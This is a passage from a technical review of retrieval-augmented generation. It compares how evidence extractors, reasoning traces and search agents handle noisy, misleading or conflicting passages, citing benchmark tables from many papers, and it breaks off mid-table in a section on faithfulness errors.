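An extractor can copy sentences, summarize the passages, or reason about them before writing down the evidence. *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) copies sentences exactly. It numbers every sentence in the retrieved documents, and a Llama 3 model outputs only the numbers of the useful ones. The system then looks up those sentences, so the model cannot change their wording. A summary can combine facts from several passages, but it can also misstate them. Extractors that reason first usually write new text as well, so they can misstate facts too.

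Each method can lose the clue that a later search needs. Suppose the first search for the Mother Love Bone question finds only the paragraph about the band. The next search then needs Andrew Wood's name.

- **Copying:** The sentence that best matches the question says that Wood died days before the planned release of "Apple". It gives only his surname. His full name is in the previous sentence, which is about his personality and songwriting and looks irrelevant.
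- **Summarising:** "The band's frontman died shortly before its first album came out" is accurate, but gives the next search nothing to work with.
- **Reasoning first:** The trace may identify Wood, while the extract leaves him out because the passage doesn't name his earlier band. The next step sees only the extract.

These losses are more likely when the extractor judges relevance only by the original question, because the question never mentions Wood. *IterCOMP* (2026) therefore alternates between reasoning and compression, gathering evidence over several rounds. In S2G-RAG, a small judge model lists what is still missing before each search, and the extractor prioritizes sentences that fill those gaps.

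### EviOmni

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, began by testing the value of the reasoning trace alone. They had DeepSeek-R1 write traces, evidence and answers for 1,000 items from Natural Questions, and kept the roughly 620 items it answered correctly. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B to write the trace and then the evidence, and another to write only the evidence.

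When the passages for a Natural Questions test question contained the answer, the extract also contained it in 75.2% of cases with reasoning and 70.8% without. On HotpotQA, it did so in 67.7% and 60.6% of cases. But reasoning also lost some answers that direct extraction kept. On HotpotQA, only the reasoning extract contained the answer in 14.5% of cases, and only the direct one in 7.3%. The reasoning traces contained the answer in 71.5% of cases, so some answers that appeared in a trace were left out of the extract. This test checks only for the final answer, so an extract that kept Malfunkshun but dropped Andrew Wood would pass.

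The full system, EviOmni, uses reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Training on one question works like this:

1. The model writes a trace, an extract and a short answer in one output, each inside its own tags.
2. It then answers the question from three different inputs: the passages and the trace without the extract, the extract alone, and everything together.
3. A program scores the output for correct answers, length and format.
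4. The program compares several outputs for the same question and adjusts the model towards the better ones.

The second step requires masking, because the trace often states the answer. EviOmni removes the masked parts from the input and computes everything again. If it only blocked the model's attention to the trace afterwards, a useless extract would score well, because the model's internal state at each token contains information from earlier tokens, and the extract's stored states could therefore still carry the answer.

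The total reward is

R = 0.8 × A + 0.1 × L + 0.1 × F

A is the average word overlap between the three answers and the reference answer. L is based on how much shorter the extract is than the passages, with the maximum score for a cut of 90% or more, and on how long the trace is relative to the extract. F is 1 if the format is correct and 0 otherwise. If the extract omits the answer but the other two inputs contain it, A falls by up to a third and R by up to 0.27. L can add at most 0.1 to R, so dropping a vital clue to save words isn't worthwhile.

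The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, for 1.5-billion-parameter models. FilCo is an extractor trained to select evidence without reasoning. With the step-by-step prompt, an untrained extractor reasons through the passages, and its output replaces them.

| Question set | Full passages | FilCo | Step-by-step prompt | EviOmni | EviOmni's compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
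| Natural Questions | 42.0% | 36.6% | 37.7% | 41.1% | 38-fold |
| TriviaQA | 57.0% | 54.1% | 54.3% | 56.8% | 39-fold |
| HotpotQA | 19.2% | 18.2% | 19.5% | 20.5% | 33-fold |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.4% | 27.5% | 37.2% | 38.8% | 42-fold |
| MuSiQue | 11.8% | 8.4% | 16.0% | 18.0% | 97-fold |

EviOmni beats FilCo by 2 to 11 points, but they were trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The step-by-step prompt is more informative about the effect of reasoning because it adds reasoning without training. On the multi-hop sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, the prompt achieves more than two-thirds of EviOmni's gain over full passages. On the first two sets, where most questions need a single fact, the prompt lowers accuracy, and EviOmni's training restores it almost to the level reached with full passages.

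The gains more likely come from the extractor having already combined the evidence than from shorter input, since FilCo cut the MuSiQue passages 68-fold and accuracy fell. Each MuSiQue question came with about ten paragraphs. If these average 100 words, the extractor's 97-fold cut leaves about ten words, which is closer to an answer than to evidence.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues also added the 7B extractor to Search-R1, a search agent. The extractor cut the retrieved text to about a ninth of its length. Average accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.4% with the 7B agent and from 39.7% to 39.9% with the 32B agent. With 500 questions per set, differences this small could be due to chance, so the main benefit is less text to process.

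### RankCoT and Self-Reasoning

*RankCoT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains Llama3-8B to write a short chain of reasoning that replaces the retrieved passages. To make training data, the model reads ten retrieved documents one at a time and reasons towards an answer from each. It then rewrites each attempt to remove stock phrases such as "According to the document". Attempts that contain the correct answer become good examples, and the others become bad ones. Preference training then teaches the model to favour the good examples when it is given five documents at once. The model therefore has to reproduce what it would have written from a helpful document while ignoring the rest.

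One case in the RankCoT paper asks for Australia's location in the world and region. RankCoT kept the expected answer, "Oceania", while an ordinary summary dropped it but kept the surrounding oceans and the land area.

Over six question sets, RankCoT raised the average score from 42.2 with raw passages to 44.6. Without preference training, a step-by-step prompt scored 41.2 and a summary prompt 41.3, both below raw passages. Wu and colleagues also gave a summariser the same training as RankCoT. On the three sets in that test, accuracy was 52.7% with raw passages, 53.7% with trained summaries and 55.0% with RankCoT. Reasoning therefore added just over one point compared with a trained summary. That gain depended on the rewriting step, since RankCoT also scored 53.7% without it.

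The Self-Reasoning framework, from Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Retrieval Augmented Language Model with Self-Reasoning*, never removes the passages. In a single output, a Llama 2 model does three things:

- It judges whether the retrieved documents are relevant and explains why.
- It cites key sentences and gives a reason for each.
- It analyses what it has written so far and gives an answer.

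GPT-4 wrote 10,000 training examples, of which 2,000 passed checks on their citations and answers. Xia, Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same examples with the reasoning left out, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons. The table gives the results for 7B models. In FEVER, the model must decide whether documents support a claim, refute it or do neither. ASQA consists of ambiguous questions that need longer answers.

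| Measure | Llama 2 with retrieval | Fine-tuned without reasoning | Self-Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, accuracy | 27.8% | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| PopQA, accuracy | 47.8% | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| FEVER, accuracy | 39.8% | 67.5% | 78.6% |
| ASQA, expected answers included | 28.5% | 28.5% | 33.9% |
| ASQA, citation precision | 13.6% | 47.2% | 66.3% |

On simple questions, nearly all the improvement comes from fine-tuning. Reasoning adds much more on FEVER and ASQA, and it greatly improves citations. None of these gains can come from shorter input, since the input still includes every passage. On FEVER, the relevance judgement seems to matter most. Removing it from the 13B model lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 72.2%, probably because the framework answers "not enough information" as soon as it judges every document irrelevant.

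### Refining documents during a search

Search agents need extraction more because every search adds text. *Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added an early form of it to a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. When the model writes a search query in its trace, the system pauses generation and fetches up to ten web pages. A separate call to the same model, named Reason-in-Documents, receives the query, the trace so far and the pages. It analyses the pages and writes a short result. Only that result enters the main trace, which then continues. Because the input includes the earlier reasoning, the module can pick out a clue that isn't in the original question.

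The closest comparison to an ablation is with the same model searching without the module. Adding the module raised average exact-match accuracy on four multi-hop sets from 41.8% to 44.0%, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 5.3%. On a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 63.6%, a difference of four questions. The module also changes how the agent reads, since without it the agent saw ten search snippets and chose which pages to open in full. The gain could therefore come from reasoning about the pages, from a shorter main trace, or from reading more pages.

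In *OThink-SRR1*, Liang, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to search, refine and reason. After each search, the model writes a refined note, and the system then deletes the retrieved documents. One example question asks for the 1900 population of the city in the same county as Eric Marcus Municipal Airport. The model's first note was "Pima County, Arizona", and its second correctly gave Tucson's population as 7,531. ReSearch, a similar agent that keeps its documents, found the same figure but answered "Tucson".

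Training rewards the model when the last set of documents contains the correct answer, and again when the last note does. A correct final answer earns no credit if that note leaves the answer out, which strongly encourages the model to preserve the final fact. Training doesn't score earlier notes, so losing an intermediate clue lowers the reward only if the search then fails.

With Qwen2.5-7B, OThink-SRR1 averaged 36.3% on four multi-hop datasets, against 35.4% for ReSearch, though it did slightly worse on HotpotQA. It used about half as many tokens as ReSearch, partly because it searched less often (2.4 times per question rather than 3.4). With the 3B model, its lead was larger (28.6% to 24.0%). Liang and colleagues did not test their system without the refinement step, so these gains may come from the rewards or the penalty for extra searches instead.

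*Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) compares raw retrieved documents with structured notes that label each document supportive, contextual or irrelevant. With the same retriever and GPT-4.1-mini, performance was substantially worse with raw documents. This supports note-taking in general, but it does not show whether the benefit came from reasoning or from better organisation.

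### When the system discards the original

If the answering model overlooks a fact in a noisy passage, the error is compute-limited, and a second reading may correct it. If a summary omits the fact and the system deletes the passage, the error becomes information-limited. Only another search can then recover the fact, and a summary that looks complete won't prompt the system to run one.

A false summary is worse than an incomplete one. In one EviOmni case, the question was which English composer, known for the opera "The Midsummer Marriage", worked with Ross Pople. The retrieved passage was about Michael Tippett, the correct answer, and mentioned Benjamin Britten as a contemporary. An extractor without reasoning wrote that Pople had worked with Britten and credited Britten with the opera. A model that still had the passage could detect the error, but a model given only the extract would have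 nothing to contradict it. A verifier that compares the answer with the extract would also accept "Britten" as faithful.

Reasoning does not always prevent such errors. In another case, EviOmni correctly reported that the passages did not say which award a book had been a finalist for. It then added that such articles are often nominated for awards like the National Magazine Award, but the correct answer was the Pulitzer Prize.

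*Highlight-Then-Summarize* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of keeping the source. Qwen3.5-Flash answered questions about documents averaging about 15,000 tokens, with or without a summary written for the question. Either Qwen3.5-Flash, in a separate pass, or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the summaries, and neither model saw the reference answers.

| What Qwen3.5-Flash received | Accuracy |
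|---|---|
| Document | 72.6% |
| Document and its own summary, 140 tokens | 69.3% |
| Document and its own summary, 600 tokens | 77.8% |
| Document and its own summary, 1,040 tokens | 85.9% |
| Claude's summary alone, 460 tokens | 93.0% |
| Document and Claude's summary | 96.7% |

Discarding the document can clearly help when a stronger model writes the summary. Even then, keeping the document cut the error rate from 7.0% to 3.3%. The model's own long summary raised accuracy by 13.3 points while making the input longer, so the benefit came from the extra pass over the document. But its shortest summary lowered accuracy even with the full document available. The model may have relied on the summary instead of the document, in which case keeping the document gives only partial protection.

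A compromise is to shorten the text but let the model reopen the original. *LightThinker++* (2026) tested this on a model's own earlier reasoning, not on retrieved documents. Irreversible compression cut accuracy from 60.1% to 53.6%. When the model could expand what it had compressed, accuracy was 60.0%, and the peak number of tokens in memory was still about 70% lower than without compression.

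## Answering from noisy or conflicting evidence

Reasoning usually helps a model combine facts from several passages it is given. It can also help the model find the right answer when sources disagree, though less reliably. It does little to keep the model from being misled by passages that closely resemble useful evidence, and in some experiments longer reasoning made models more likely to include an irrelevant detail in the answer.

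### The same passages with reasoning on and off

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LiR³AG*, tested Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the same retrieved passages, with reasoning on and with it turned off by a tag in the prompt. The table gives F1, which here measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Question set | 8B, off → on | 14B, off → on | 32B, off → on |
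|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.3 → 44.5 (+4.2) | 44.1 → 45.7 (+1.6) | 45.2 → 50.1 (+4.9) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 48.9 → 60.4 (+11.5) | 53.7 → 60.3 (+6.6) | 50.3 → 63.4 (+13.1) |
| MultiHop-RAG | 61.1 → 61.3 (+0.2) | 63.7 → 61.5 (−2.2) | 66.8 → 65.4 (−1.4) |
| MuSiQue | 23.9 → 37.9 (+14.0) | 27.7 → 35.0 (+7.3) | 31.6 → 41.0 (+9.4) |

The largest gain was 14.0 points, for the 8B model on MuSiQue, a relative gain of 59%. The paper also mentions a maximum of 16.0% on MuSiQue, which matches neither figure. The 8B model with reasoning beat the 32B model without it on both MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Gains were much smaller on HotpotQA, where shortcuts often work.

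MultiHop-RAG is the exception. Chen, Huang and colleagues suggest that its passages already suit multi-step questions, so extra reasoning leads the model away from a direct answer. They did not test this explanation.

Part of the gain may come from something other than better use of the passages, because reasoning also helped when the models answered MuSiQue questions from memory. It added 3.4 points at 8B, 10.3 at 14B and 5.5 at 32B. Most of the improvement at 8B therefore seems to depend on having documents. At 14B, reasoning helped less with documents than without them.

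To see how the models used the passages, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini label the reasoning traces for 500 HotpotQA questions. In 58.8% of the traces, the model reasoned directly from the retrieved text. In 39.0%, it compared the text with its own knowledge or filled gaps from memory, usually because the passages were irrelevant. The other 2.2% were unclear. Traces of the second type are longer because the model typically notes that a passage "doesn't mention" the fact, then draws on memory. These labels describe only what the model wrote, which may differ from how it reached the answer.

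### Ordering the evidence instead

Chen, Huang and colleagues then tried to get the same benefit without a reasoning model. Their system, also called LiR³AG, works in four steps:

1. A retriever fetches five passages.
2. GPT-4o-mini drops the irrelevant ones and puts the rest in the order in which the question needs them.
3. GPT-4o-mini then turns them into numbered reasoning steps.
4. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, answers from those steps.

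For the Mother Love Bone question, step one would identify Andrew Wood as the singer who died, and step two would name Malfunkshun as his earlier band, leaving the answering model little to infer.

This system beat the 32B reasoning model on all four sets, by about 2 points on three of them and by 5.4 on MuSiQue (46.4 to 41.0). Compared with reasoning, it cut output tokens by 98% and total time by 58.6%. However, the input token count covers only what the answering model reads, not the roughly 770 tokens per question that go to GPT-4o-mini.

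GPT-4o-mini does the filtering and ordering, which is most of the difficult work, so the result does not show that an 8B model can match a 32B one unaided. When Qwen3-8B also did these steps, F1 on MuSiQue was 34.4, and when Qwen3-32B did them, it was 37.1. Both scores are below the 37.9 that Qwen3-8B reaches by reasoning over the raw passages. Still, 34.4 is 10.5 points above Qwen3-8B's score without reasoning, so explicit filtering and ordering recovered about three-quarters of the gain from reasoning.

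GPT-4o-mini also seems to contribute facts of its own. With the retriever removed, the system scored 29.3 on MuSiQue, compared with 10.9 for Qwen3-8B answering alone from memory. Removing either the filter or step construction lowered the score to between 23 and 24, about the same as plain RAG.

### Irrelevant text and lookalikes

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested distraction using questions that are otherwise very easy. A prompt tells the model that it has, for example, an apple and an orange, and ends by asking how many fruits it has. The correct answer is always two. Between these facts and the question, the researchers inserted one to five irrelevant items, such as statements about probabilities or snippets of Python code.

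They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one set-up, they asked for a particular reasoning budget or effort level. In the other, they let the model reason freely, sampled five responses to each question and sorted them by length.

- **Claude Opus 4** was nearly perfect with little reasoning. With longer reasoning it fell to about 85–90% with the probability statements, and to about 80% with code when given larger budgets.
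- **DeepSeek-R1**, given five probability statements, fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest. Accuracy did not fall this way when the researchers set the budget.
- **OpenAI's o3** stayed mostly stable with probability statements. With code, it improved at higher effort settings.

The budget results are better evidence than the sorted samples that longer reasoning causes errors, because the researchers changed the length themselves. In the sorted samples, a model may have written more because it was already confused. In the traces, models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the distracting details and tried to use everything in the prompt.

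This result comes from 2025 models doing a counting task, so it doesn't establish how often the same thing happens in factual question answering. The effect doesn't appear in every arithmetic test either, since models kept high accuracy as they reasoned longer on an existing set of word problems with irrelevant sentences.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, ran a test closer to retrieval. They gave seven reasoning models questions from 11 benchmarks, either unchanged or with added text. The added text was a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a "hard negative", which a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. They removed any added text that did help answer the question. The table shows results for four of the models on two sets of multi-hop questions.

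| Model | MuSiQue: clean | Random document | Hard negative | MultiHop-RAG: clean | Random document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 28.0 |

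Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best scores on clean input, but hard negatives lowered them by about 50 points on each set. Random documents usually lowered scores less, although one random document lowered DeepSeek-R1-0528's score on MultiHop-RAG by 29 points.

As the added text became more similar to the question, reasoning traces grew longer and accuracy fell. Longer distractors did not produce longer outputs, so the models seem to reason more because the text is plausible, not because there is more of it. But Lee and colleagues did not set reasoning budgets or test the same models with reasoning off, so their results show that reasoning fails to protect these models from distractors, but not that it lowers their accuracy.

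Giving the models retrievers and calculators improved their scores on clean input but lowered them on noisy input. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the models reusing early guesses in later steps, and partly to repeated searches based on contaminated context.

Training helped more than prompting. With hard negatives, Qwen3-4B averaged 24.6 across the 11 benchmarks, and a prompt designed for large contexts raised the average to 25.0. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised it to 31.5, and adding a reward for copying or paraphrasing the useful information during reasoning raised it to 33.4.

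A long trace may also make it harder to retrieve a fact that is plainly in the prompt, which *RecaLLM* (2026) calls being "lost in thought". In its test, a model solves a maths problem and uses the result as the key to an entry in a dictionary supplied in the prompt. When asked for an entry directly, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the correct value 80.6% of the time at short context lengths. The researchers then took cases where it had solved the problem correctly, stopped it just before it looked up the value, and inserted the right key and the exact opening of the entry. The model completed only 40.7% of these entries correctly. It is a small model without special reasoning training, but the error is clearly compute-limited.

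### Search results that mislead

Synthetic distractors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. For *SEALQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote questions that draw ambiguous, outdated or contradictory results from an ordinary web search. SEAL-HARD has 254 of these questions. SEAL-0 is a subset of 111 that GPT-4.1 and several other models without reasoning failed in all 10 to 15 attempts. Their near-zero scores on SEAL-0 result from how the researchers chose the questions.

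The table compares accuracy on SEAL-HARD with and without search. "Inserted" means the researchers put Google results into the prompt, and "built-in" means ChatGPT's own search tool.

| Model | Search method | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Inserted | 22.4% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (later version) | Inserted | 19.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Inserted | 4.3% | 11.4% |
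| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | Inserted | 10.6% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4.1 (no reasoning) | Inserted | 15.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 (no reasoning) | Built-in | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5, high effort | Built-in | 37.8% | 63.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 lost half its accuracy while GPT-5 gained 26 points, but the models differed in search procedure as well as ability. DeepSeek-R1 could use only the results of one fixed procedure, while GPT-5 used ChatGPT's built-in search, a tool that OpenAI's models have learned to use. GPT-4.1, tested both ways, scored 5.9 points higher with built-in search, so the procedure clearly matters. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage because Pham and colleagues tested it after publishing the questions and could not prevent it from finding them online.

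Bad search results hurt DeepSeek-R1 mainly on questions it could already answer. Its accuracy on facts from before 2024 fell from 35.6% to 14.8%, while its accuracy on facts from 2025 rose from 0% to only 5.4%.

Noise is only part of the difficulty, since even when models received just the document with the correct answer, GPT-4.1 scored 48.0%, DeepSeek-R1-0528 49.2% and o3-mini 56.7%. Many questions require counting or sorting entries in a table, for example to find the baseball player with the most cards sold for over a million dollars. On a sample of 50 questions, five researchers averaged 38.8% with open web search and 50.4% with five selected links, one of which had the answer.

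Reasoning can also lead a model to skip a search that it needs. When GPT-5 at high effort was asked which two countries share the longest continuous border, it reasoned that this was a stable fact and that it did not need to browse, then answered Canada and the United States. The expected answer is Kazakhstan and Russia, because Canada's border with Alaska is separate from the rest of its border with the United States.

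Pham and colleagues also varied reasoning effort on SEAL-0. The number of correct answers, out of 111, is in brackets.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.8% (2) | 2.7% (3) | 1.8% (2) |
| o4-mini | 6.3% (7) | 5.4% (6) | 4.5% (5) |
| o3 | 11.7% (13) | 17.1% (19) | 14.4% (16) |

They suggest that long chains of thought amplify misleading information. The figures are consistent with this but can't establish it, since each drop from medium to high effort is only one to three questions. There is stronger support for the finding that more effort didn't reliably improve results. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern, scoring 43.2% at its best setting.

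Newer models have not always scored higher. *EvoSkill* (2026) reports 26.6% on SEAL-0 for Claude Opus 4.5 working in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Accuracy rose to 38.7% after an automated process wrote reusable instructions for the agent, one of which required it to try other readings of the question's terms and check several sources before answering. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) ran a GPT-5.4 agent on 100 SEAL-HARD questions with three commercial search services and got 25, 25 and 26 correct answers. These scores are far below the older GPT-5's 63.8%, though the samples and the agents' set-ups differ. The agent answered 44 of the questions correctly with at least one of the services, so much of the remaining error depends on what it finds and opens.

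### When documents contradict memory

DeepSeek-R1's losses on older facts are an example of what researchers call a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds:

- **Context–memory conflict:** a document contradicts what the model learned in training.
- **Inter-context conflict:** the documents contradict each other.
- **Intra-memory conflict:** the model's own knowledge is inconsistent, so it answers differently when the wording of a question changes.

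Models have no fixed preference between documents and memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments that seem to disagree. When Longpre and colleagues swapped a name in a passage, models answered from memory 47% of the time. When Xie and colleagues supplied fluent, coherent text for a false answer, models followed it 96% of the time. The quality of the false evidence probably explains the difference. Recent models are also susceptible. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it should answer from memory fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it saw highly plausible conflicting text.

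The correct behaviour depends on the application. A company that has changed its prices wants the model to use the new price list, but a user whose search returns a hoax wants the model to ignore it. Benchmarks also differ in which behaviour they count as correct, so a method that improves scores on one may lower them on another.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, tested the first kind of behaviour, counting the document's answer as correct even if it was false. They separated two types of error. In the first, the model answers from memory instead of the document. In the second, it relies on the document but takes the wrong answer from it. On a version of MuSiQue with conflicting facts, a standard system made the first error on 13.6% of questions and the second on 5.2%. A method that forces the output closer to the document cut the first to 7.3% but raised the second to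 14.3%, so total errors increased.

Plain step-by-step reasoning did not resolve these conflicts either. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 67.0% accuracy over four question sets when given the document alone and 64.8% when also prompted to reason step by step. The prompt raised accuracy on two sets but lowered it from 67.8% to 52.7% on MuSiQue. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to the model increasingly treating the document as unreliable while it reasons.

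Zhang and colleagues' method makes the model explicitly compare its beliefs with the document. The model first writes down what it believes about the question, and the system finds the parts of the document closest to those beliefs. The model then drafts an answer from those parts and judges whether they are sufficient. If they aren't, it adds more of the document and answers again. This raised average accuracy to 81.9%. Accuracy was still 79.8% without the step-by-step reasoning, so most of the benefit came from directing the model to the disputed facts. They tested only small models without reasoning training, and a modern reasoning model might make such comparisons unprompted.

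### Familiar and invented facts

A model's memory can also influence its answers when nothing in the document is misleading. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles and wrote 12 questions for each. They then made ten versions of each text, replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones while keeping sums and timelines consistent. The original and altered texts require the same reasoning, so a model that relied only on the text should do equally well on both.

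| Model | Accuracy, factual | Accuracy, fictitious | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct (no reasoning) | 69.25% | 66.42% | 2.83 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 5.31 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 94.25% | 89.90% | 4.35 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 92.67% | 88.31% | 4.36 |

Reasoning clearly helped on questions that require more than finding a stated fact. OLMo-3-7B-Think beat the Instruct model on these by 15.0 points with factual texts and 12.6 with fictitious ones. The two models were trained differently, however, so reasoning at answer time may not account for the whole gap.

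The gpt-oss-20b results isolate the effect of effort better because the model stays the same. Accuracy peaked at medium effort on both versions and fell by about 1.6 points at high effort, a statistically significant decline. Unlike the SEAL-0 curves, these results show a small harm from too much reasoning. The gap between factual and fictitious texts remained at every setting and did not change significantly between settings.

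Mixing real and invented facts made the task even harder. As Tighidet and colleagues replaced more of the names and numbers, accuracy fell until about half were invented, then partly recovered. A completely unfamiliar text seems easier to follow than one that contradicts some familiar facts and agrees with others.

Yet the models in *MemoReason* rarely gave the real-world answer. Across nine models, it made up only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions about fictitious texts. In *FaithfulRAG*, by contrast, relying on memory over the text was the main error. *FaithfulRAG* tested older, smaller models and changed isolated facts instead of inventing whole worlds. The models in *MemoReason* seem to follow a text better when its names and numbers are familiar.

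### Placing the passages inside the trace

RAG systems normally put retrieved passages in the prompt. In *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Guo and Ni (2025) put them at the start of the reasoning trace instead, a method they call Passage Injection. They hoped that a model trained to find mistakes in its own reasoning would check the passages in the same way. In one example, a passage places Northern Ireland in the United States. The model repeated the error when the passage was in the prompt but corrected it when the passage was in the trace.

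Passage Injection also adds an instruction about how to use the passages. To separate the two effects, Tang and colleagues tested a version that put only the instruction in the trace and left the passages in the prompt. The table gives average F1 over four question sets, with five retrieved passages per question.

| Model | No passages | Passages in prompt | Instruction in trace | Passages and instruction in trace |
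|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 27.4 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.9 | 36.3 | 40.2 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.5 | 40.6 | 39.8 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 30.2 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 43.8 |

For the two smaller Qwen3 models, the instruction alone produced more than three-quarters of the gain. The position of the passages clearly mattered only for Qwen3-32B. The distilled model, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, gained little from either change.

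Passage Injection helps mainly by limiting the damage from bad passages. On one group of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, Qwen3-8B scored 40.0 without passages, 30.7 with them in the prompt, and 53.3 with them in the reasoning trace. When every passage contained the answer, the larger models did about equally well with either placement. Passage Injection also did better than putting passages in the prompt when the passages were random or had been altered to contain a false answer. Tang and colleagues counted the real-world answer as correct for the altered passages, so the same tendency to disregard a passage could cause errors when the document is newer than the model's training data.

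These gains did not come from longer deliberation. On ComplexWebQuestions, one of the four sets, Qwen3-32B's average output fell from 2,267 to 1,199 characters. The gains seem to have depended more on what the model attended to while reasoning than on how long it reasoned.

### Noise that reasoning can detect

SealQA's annotators also labelled each question by whether they expected its search results to be conflicting (a mix of correct and misleading answers) or unhelpful (no correct answer). The table shows accuracy on SEAL-HARD before and after search.

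| Model | Search method | Conflicting results | Unhelpful results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout (no reasoning) | Inserted | 7.6% → 6.9% | 3.6% → 4.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | Inserted | 13.9% → 24.3% | 6.4% → 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Inserted | 23.6% → 12.5% | 20.9% → 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Inserted | 20.1% → 18.1% | 18.2% → 11.8% |
| GPT-5, high effort | Built-in | 38.9% → 64.6% | 36.4% → 62.7% |

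When results conflict, errors are compute-limited, meaning a model can in principle avoid them by comparing dates, names and sources. gpt-oss-120b gained more than 10 points on such questions, but neither version of DeepSeek-R1 gained anything, so the ability to reason is not enough by itself. When the results are unhelpful, errors are information-limited unless the model remembers the answer, and gpt-oss-120b gained less than a point. GPT-5 gained about 26 points on both types of question, probably because it could write new queries and look beyond the first results.

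Reasoning is most useful when the model can identify the noise from the supplied text, as when a passage is off topic or another source corrects a claim. It is least dependable when a misleading passage closely resembles the evidence or when all the search results are wrong. In those cases, a longer reasoning trace can make the misleading material influence the answer more, and a new search is more likely to help.

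## Whether the reasoning follows the evidence

A model can receive the right passages and answer correctly without using them properly. It can also reach the right answer in its reasoning and then give a different one. Scoring only the final answer doesn't reveal either problem, which matters when a verifier or a user reads the reasoning trace to decide whether to trust the answer.

*Effective and Transparent RAG* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a correct answer with unsupported reasoning. The question was which political party a Kansas official belonged to, and it described him only as the person who ran commerce and housing for the state's 42nd governor. One passage identifies the governor as Joan Finney, and another describes her commerce secretary, Bob Knight, as a Republican mayor. The model selected both passages and correctly answered "Republican". But its stated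 reason was that a Democratic governor had appointed Knight, which does not imply that he was a Republican.

*From Sufficiency to Reflection* (He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan, 2025) gives an example of a model that reasoned correctly but gave the wrong answer. Asked whether Dennis E. Nolan or Humberto Anguiano was born first, the model found their birth years, 1872 and 1910, and concluded that Nolan was born first, but answered "Humberto Anguiano".

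### Where the errors arise

To see how common such errors are, He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to search and reason, then gave it 500 questions from each of two multi-hop datasets. GPT-4o, given the correct answer, judged whether the retrieved documents and the reasoning contained enough information to derive it.

| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 239 of 500 | 407 of 500 |
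| Wrong, with insufficient material | 125 (52% of wrong answers) | 280 (69%) |
| Wrong, with sufficient material | 114 (48%) | 127 (31%) |
| Error rate when the material was sufficient | 32% | 58% |

The paper's text swaps the 48% and 31% figures, but the shares shown here match its counts. Missing information caused most of the errors on both sets. On MuSiQue, the model also failed on more than half of the questions for which it had enough information. Those errors are limited by compute, and more searching would not fix them.

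He et al. also sorted wrong answers by hand into five types. They don't say which question set the answers came from, but the subtotals match 2WikiMultiHopQA.

| Material | Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient | Search found the wrong entity | 30.2% | The model confused the founder of Leister Technologies with the founder of Esselte Leitz |
| Insufficient | Model stopped with partial information | 22.1% | It guessed who a baron's father was, then where he was buried |
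| Sufficient | Reasoning departed from the evidence | 16.4% | It gave the grandfather of a man's wife as his father-in-law |
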